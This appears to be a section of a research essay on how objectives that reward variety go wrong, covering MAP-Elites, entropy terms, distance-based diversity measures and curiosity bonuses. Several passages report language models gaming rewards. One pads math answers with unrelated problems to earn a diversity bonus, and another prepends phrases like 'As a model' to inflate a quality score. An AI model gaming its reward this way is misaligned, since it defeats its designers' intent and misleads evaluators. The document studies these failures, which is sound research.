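Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems. About 30 percent of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted in an earlier step. Most of each run's budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Mouret and Clune had argued that MAP-Elites avoids cycling because it keeps a record of which cells it has filled. But a search can avoid cycling through cells while the programs inside them keep returning to the same code.

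### Variety as a means and variety as the goal

Most of these systems use variety to find a better optimum. Novelty search stops when one candidate solves the task, and a user of AlphaEvolve typically wants the best program. For these uses, Gupta and colleagues' comparison is the right test, and if a greedy search finds an equally good program, the user loses nothing by dropping the varied population. This test matters little to someone who wants the varied set itself. A drug company might want the best molecule of every size, and a greedy search that found a slightly better molecule would not supply the others.

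A varied search also does not produce a varied outcome by itself. Suppose MAP-Elites discovers A, B and C, each in its own cell. The map records the value of each type but not how to divide the 100 units of resource between them. A planner with an additive objective would put everything into A. The search kept C only because it might lead to other solutions.

The designer's choice of descriptors determines which variety the map preserves. If A and B share a cell and C has its own, the map keeps A and C. With a finer grid, it keeps all three. But if the descriptor is colour, and A is red while B and C are both blue, B replaces C and the map loses the only type that is unlike the others, even though the algorithm has worked correctly.

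*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for ranking search results, describes each program by the length of its code and its edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) from the rest of the population. These descriptors are easy to compute for any program, but a program and a longer version of the same algorithm can occupy different cells, while two unrelated algorithms of similar length may compete for the same one. MadEvolve uses distances between embeddings instead, so which programs count as similar depends on the model that produced the embeddings.

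A full map may contain less variety than it seems to. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that high-performing solutions tend to have much in common, so even solutions that fill every cell probably come from a small region of the space of possible designs. Robots that walk in thousands of different ways could have very similar control settings, so whether they count as varied depends on which of the two we compare.

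The robot experiment succeeded with descriptors drawn at random because variety was only a means of finding gaits that still worked after an injury, and any spread of gaits was likely to include some. Someone who wants variety for its own sake needs to choose descriptors more carefully, since the wrong ones would fill the map with differences that person does not value.

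## How objectives that reward variety go wrong

When we add a variety term to an objective, the best plan raises that term in whatever way least reduces the rest of the objective. This may not produce the variety the designer wanted.

### Worthless types

Suppose we add a million types worth nothing to the running example and maximize average worth plus entropy at a temperature of 1. In the exponential solution, A, B and C have weights of about 22,026, 8,103 and 403, or 30,533 together. Each worthless type has a weight of 1, so together they have a weight of a million and get 97 percent of the stock. Average worth falls from 9.68 points to 0.29, yet the objective rises from 10.3 to 13.8.

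At a temperature of 0.5, the worthless types would get only 0.2 percent. But the safe temperature depends on how many worthless types there are. If there were a trillion, they would get more than 99.9 percent even at 0.5. Roughly, they get the majority once the temperature times the logarithm of their number exceeds the worth of the best type.

Language models have this problem at every step. They choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 150,000, but only a few tokens make sense at any point. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that an entropy term moves probability to all the others. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of producing a senseless token, a text of 512 tokens contains none 60 percent of the time, and a text of 4,096 tokens contains none less than 2 percent of the time.

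Their experiments with a small model fit this account. On competition mathematics, light entropy weights improved accuracy when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every weight they tried reduced accuracy when the limit was 4,096 or more. On a number puzzle, the heaviest weight cut accuracy from 64 percent to almost zero. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that strong entropy terms turned coherent solutions into largely meaningless tokens.

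Huang and colleagues address this by counting entropy only among the two most probable tokens, or among the smallest group of tokens that holds 99 percent of the probability. They report better results than with ordinary training or a standard entropy term. The method assumes that the model already ranks good continuations near the top, so it does not help with good ideas to which the model gives low probability.

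### Extremes

Measures based on distance have a different weakness. Suppose three types lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, the middle one has share $m$, and the ends share the rest equally. Rao's index, the average distance between two random units, is then

$$Q = 4\cdot\frac{1-m}{2}\cdot m + 4\Big(\frac{1-m}{2}\Big)^2 = 1 - m^2.$$

Giving each of the three types an equal share scores 0.89, while giving half to each of the two end types scores 1, the maximum. This leaves out the middle type, and it would leave out any number of types between the ends. *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) gives a four-species example where the best shares are a half, 0, 0 and a half. With other distances between the species, all four survive.

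Leinster attributes the instinct that no species should disappear to an assumption that the differences between species matter a great deal. That is a fair reply when the species that disappears nearly duplicates another, but the middle type here is as far from each end as it could be.

Squaring the distances strengthens the effect, because Rao's index then equals twice the variance of the types' positions, as *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes. Giving 10 percent to the middle type lowers the index by 1 percent with plain distances and by 10 percent with squared ones. The squared case applies to text and images when the difference between two items is measured as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is half the squared distance between the embeddings once they are scaled to length 1.

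The formula that converts distance into similarity can determine whether the most diverse mixture includes an intermediate type. Suppose three types lie on a line, with neighbors at distance 1. If similarity is $1 - d/2$, where $d$ is distance, the mixture with the highest Leinster–Cobbold diversity leaves out the middle type. If similarity is $e^{-d}$, the middle type makes up 24 percent of the most diverse mixture.

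*Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) shows the same effect in two dimensions. The average distance between 16 points in a square is greatest when four points coincide at each corner, where it is 0.91 times the side length. Spreading the points evenly reduces it to 0.71 times the side length.

They find that rewarding distance to the nearest neighbour works better, because it pushes the closest points apart. The smallest distance between 16 points in a square is greatest when they form an even four-by-four grid, but 12 of those points lie on the boundary. In a ten-dimensional grid with four points per side, fewer than one point in a thousand lies away from the boundary. If the space has no boundary, an item can always score higher by being less like the others.

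Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then took 100 recommendations from each version:

| Training objective | Recommendations out of 100 | Effective number of cities (order 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality plus average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, two others 15 | 3.0 |
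| Quality plus determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, eight others 14 | 4.6 |

Chen and colleagues explain the second row by saying that average distance tends to favour a few widely separated clusters. Determinantal point processes use the determinant of the similarity table, and this determinant penalizes such clusters. But two answers that are far apart in the embeddings may not seem far apart to a traveller. For example, New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South.

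### Noise

Maximizing entropy also favours static over pictures. If a coin toss sets each pixel of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image, the images have 784 bits of entropy. If a generator instead chooses evenly among a billion recognizable pictures, its images have only about 30 bits. Almost every possible image is static, so this is the worthless-types problem again, although each piece of static differs from all the others.

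Curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning have a related weakness. When a task rarely gives a reward, researchers often add a bonus for situations that the agent predicts badly or has not seen before. Yuri Burda and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that if the environment contains a television showing random images, the agent keeps watching it. The agent can never predict the next image, so the bonus never runs out. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls robust exploration in such environments an open problem.

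*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that had a novelty bonus with one that only pursued a goal. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television. It also visited 91 percent of the possible states, against 36 percent for the other agent, because the count included states that the television's noise created. Measuring exploration by coverage therefore makes the distracted agent look better.

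### Trivial differences and gamed scores

A poor similarity measure rewards trivial variety. Suppose a planner makes a hundred shades of A, as under Unification, and the true similarity between any two shades is 0.99. The Leinster–Cobbold formula then gives 1.01 effective types. If the measure wrongly puts the similarity at 0.5, the formula gives 1.98, more than the 1.82 for an even mixture of A and C, and making the shades doesn't reduce total worth.

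The formula that turns similarities into a score can also misjudge diversity. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements: the score should rise when any distance rises, replacing a duplicate with any non-duplicate should raise the score, and small changes in distance should not make the score jump. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. In one example, the determinant rises from 0.278 to 0.312 when two of three items become more alike. In another, the Vendi Score falls when an item moves away from both others. They built two measures that meet all three requirements, but both are impractical to compute for large sets. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, adds that whether the Vendi Score treats duplicates properly depends on the similarity function and how the user scales it.

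Training a model against such a score exposes the score's faults. Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers to school mathematics problems and added a bonus for varied responses. The model learned to solve the problem and then append unrelated material, such as a question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. They then multiplied the bonus by the similarity between the response and the original question, but the model appended text that was only superficially related, such as a problem about walking Bobby's dog after one about Bobby's lunch breaks.

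*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports similar gaming. It trains a language model to give six answers to each request, one for each numbered role, and rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest of the other five. The model sometimes mixed languages when there was no penalty for switching. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the model's answers were more diverse than those of any other version they tried, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in roles.

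Even the full method produces some odd variety. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, its six answers were *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Four of these titles contain "night", which suggests that the model varied a template.

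### Multiplying, floors and caps

The table applies three common cures to the example with a million worthless types. All but the second row use a temperature of 1:

| Objective | A | B | C | Worthless types | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth plus entropy | 2% | 1% | 0.04% | 97% | 0.29 |
| Worth times effective number of types | 7% | 2% | 0.1% | 91% | 0.89 |
| Worth plus entropy, only types worth at least 5 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 9.68 |
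| Worth plus entropy, entropy term capped at 1 point | 82% | 15% | 0.1% | 3% | 9.53 |

Multiplying average worth by the diversity of the whole outcome barely helps. The best shares still follow the exponential formula, with the plan's average worth as the temperature, and because of the few valuable units, variety among all the others still raises the score.

Multiplying quality by difference works better unit by unit, because a worthless unit then gets no reward however unusual it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduce Darling, which combines quality with a learned measure of difference, and report that both quality and novelty improved on five benchmarks. *Forty Shades of Blue*, which describes Darling's reward as a product, reports a less favorable result on a different task, proposing future research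 papers. One version of Darling more than tripled the diversity of the model's proposals but lowered their quality score from 4.25 to 2.33. This comparison comes from researchers with a competing method.

A product also requires a quality scale on which zero means worthless. If we add 100 to every worth, a worthless unit scores 100 and A scores 110, so the difference in quality hardly affects the product. Types of very low worth can still make up most of the stock if there are enough such types, as they did under the logarithmic rule.

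A quality floor rewards variety only when quality is high enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets the floor for each request above the worst of five answers from the original model. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together was more fragile, because a low weight on diversity had little effect and higher weights reduced accuracy when the model answered in roles. *GARDO* (2025) uses a similar condition for image generators, so that they aren't rewarded for aberrant pictures.

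In the running example, a floor of 5 removes the worthless types, but a floor of 7 would also remove C, the only type unlike A. Typical quality can also fall to about the level of the floor. If the million types were worth 5.01 each, they would pass the floor of 5 and make up 99.98 percent of the stock. Low-welfare confinement guards the Saturation View against a similar outcome, in which most lives are barely good, by limiting how much variety such lives can have.

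Rewarding variety also requires a measure of quality, and a model can game that measure too. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, the program that scored quality tended to favour long answers. One model learned to begin with needless phrases such as "As a model", and its score on a separate benchmark fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the phrases raised the score only to 3.3.

A cap limits the total reward for variety. If the variety term can add at most 1 point, the best plan can't lose more than 1 point of average worth, because the planner could always choose all A and get 10. This limit holds no matter how many worthless types there are, but the cap doesn't improve the variety the planner chooses. In the table, 3 percent of the stock still goes to worthless types and almost none goes to C.

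*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward for each answer and gives it only for correct solutions, and reports that this limited gaming. Chen and colleagues' padded answers would still meet the second condition, because each contained a correct solution. Chen and colleagues avoided the padding by using a program that scores the whole response, but the same kind of program rewarded "As a model".

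### Measures of interesting structure

Some measures try to separate structure from both repetition and noise. Charles Bennett's logical depth is, roughly, the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A blank page is shallow because it has a short description and takes almost no time to produce. A page of static has no description much shorter than a list of its pixels, but copying the list is quick, so static is shallow too. The result of a long simulation can be deep because its description is short but the computer still has to run every step.

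Moshe Koppel's measure, called sophistication, is the length of the part of an object's shortest description that captures its regularities, leaving out random detail. For a photograph of a face with static in the background, it includes the description of the face but not the particular pixels of the static.

Neither measure needs a list of types to discount copies. A second copy of an object adds hardly anything to the depth or sophistication of a collection, because "the same again" is a short instruction. A hundred copies of A in different shades add little more than a list of colours. However, no general procedure can find an object's shortest description, so any practical version of these measures depends on an approximation. The result of a long, pointless calculation can also be as deep as a history of life on Earth, so somebody still has to judge which structure is worth having.

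In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for its errors. This reward, called learning progress, depends on what the observing agent can learn. If the agent's error on a pattern falls from 8 to 4, it has learned something and gets a reward. If its error on television static stays at 8, it gets no reward and has no reason to keep watching.

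Hou and colleagues implement this idea with two models. One predicts what the agent will see next, and the other estimates the error that the first model's previous version would have made. The reward is the logarithm of the estimated old error minus the logarithm of the new error. In a maze with 2,176 reachable states, their agent explored more than any other method tested when a wall showed random pixels or when the agent saw random pictures while standing idle. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better.

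In a second task, driving a car in a valley, noise lowered their agent's coverage from 77 to 67 percent, while one competing method fell from 91 to 13. Another competing method, the best without noise at 91 percent, still reached 61 percent with it. The difference between 67 and 61 percent could be chance, since each method had five runs and results varied widely. Their method does protect against noise, but in this task it covered considerably less than both competing methods when there was no noise.

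A reward for learning progress depends on the learner. A pattern too complex for the learner looks like noise, and one it has mastered gives no reward, however valuable the pattern is. An agent with a good memory could earn rewards by memorizing a telephone directory. The reward also ends when there is nothing left to learn, so a planner who maximized it would have no reason to preserve a varied world once the observer understood it.
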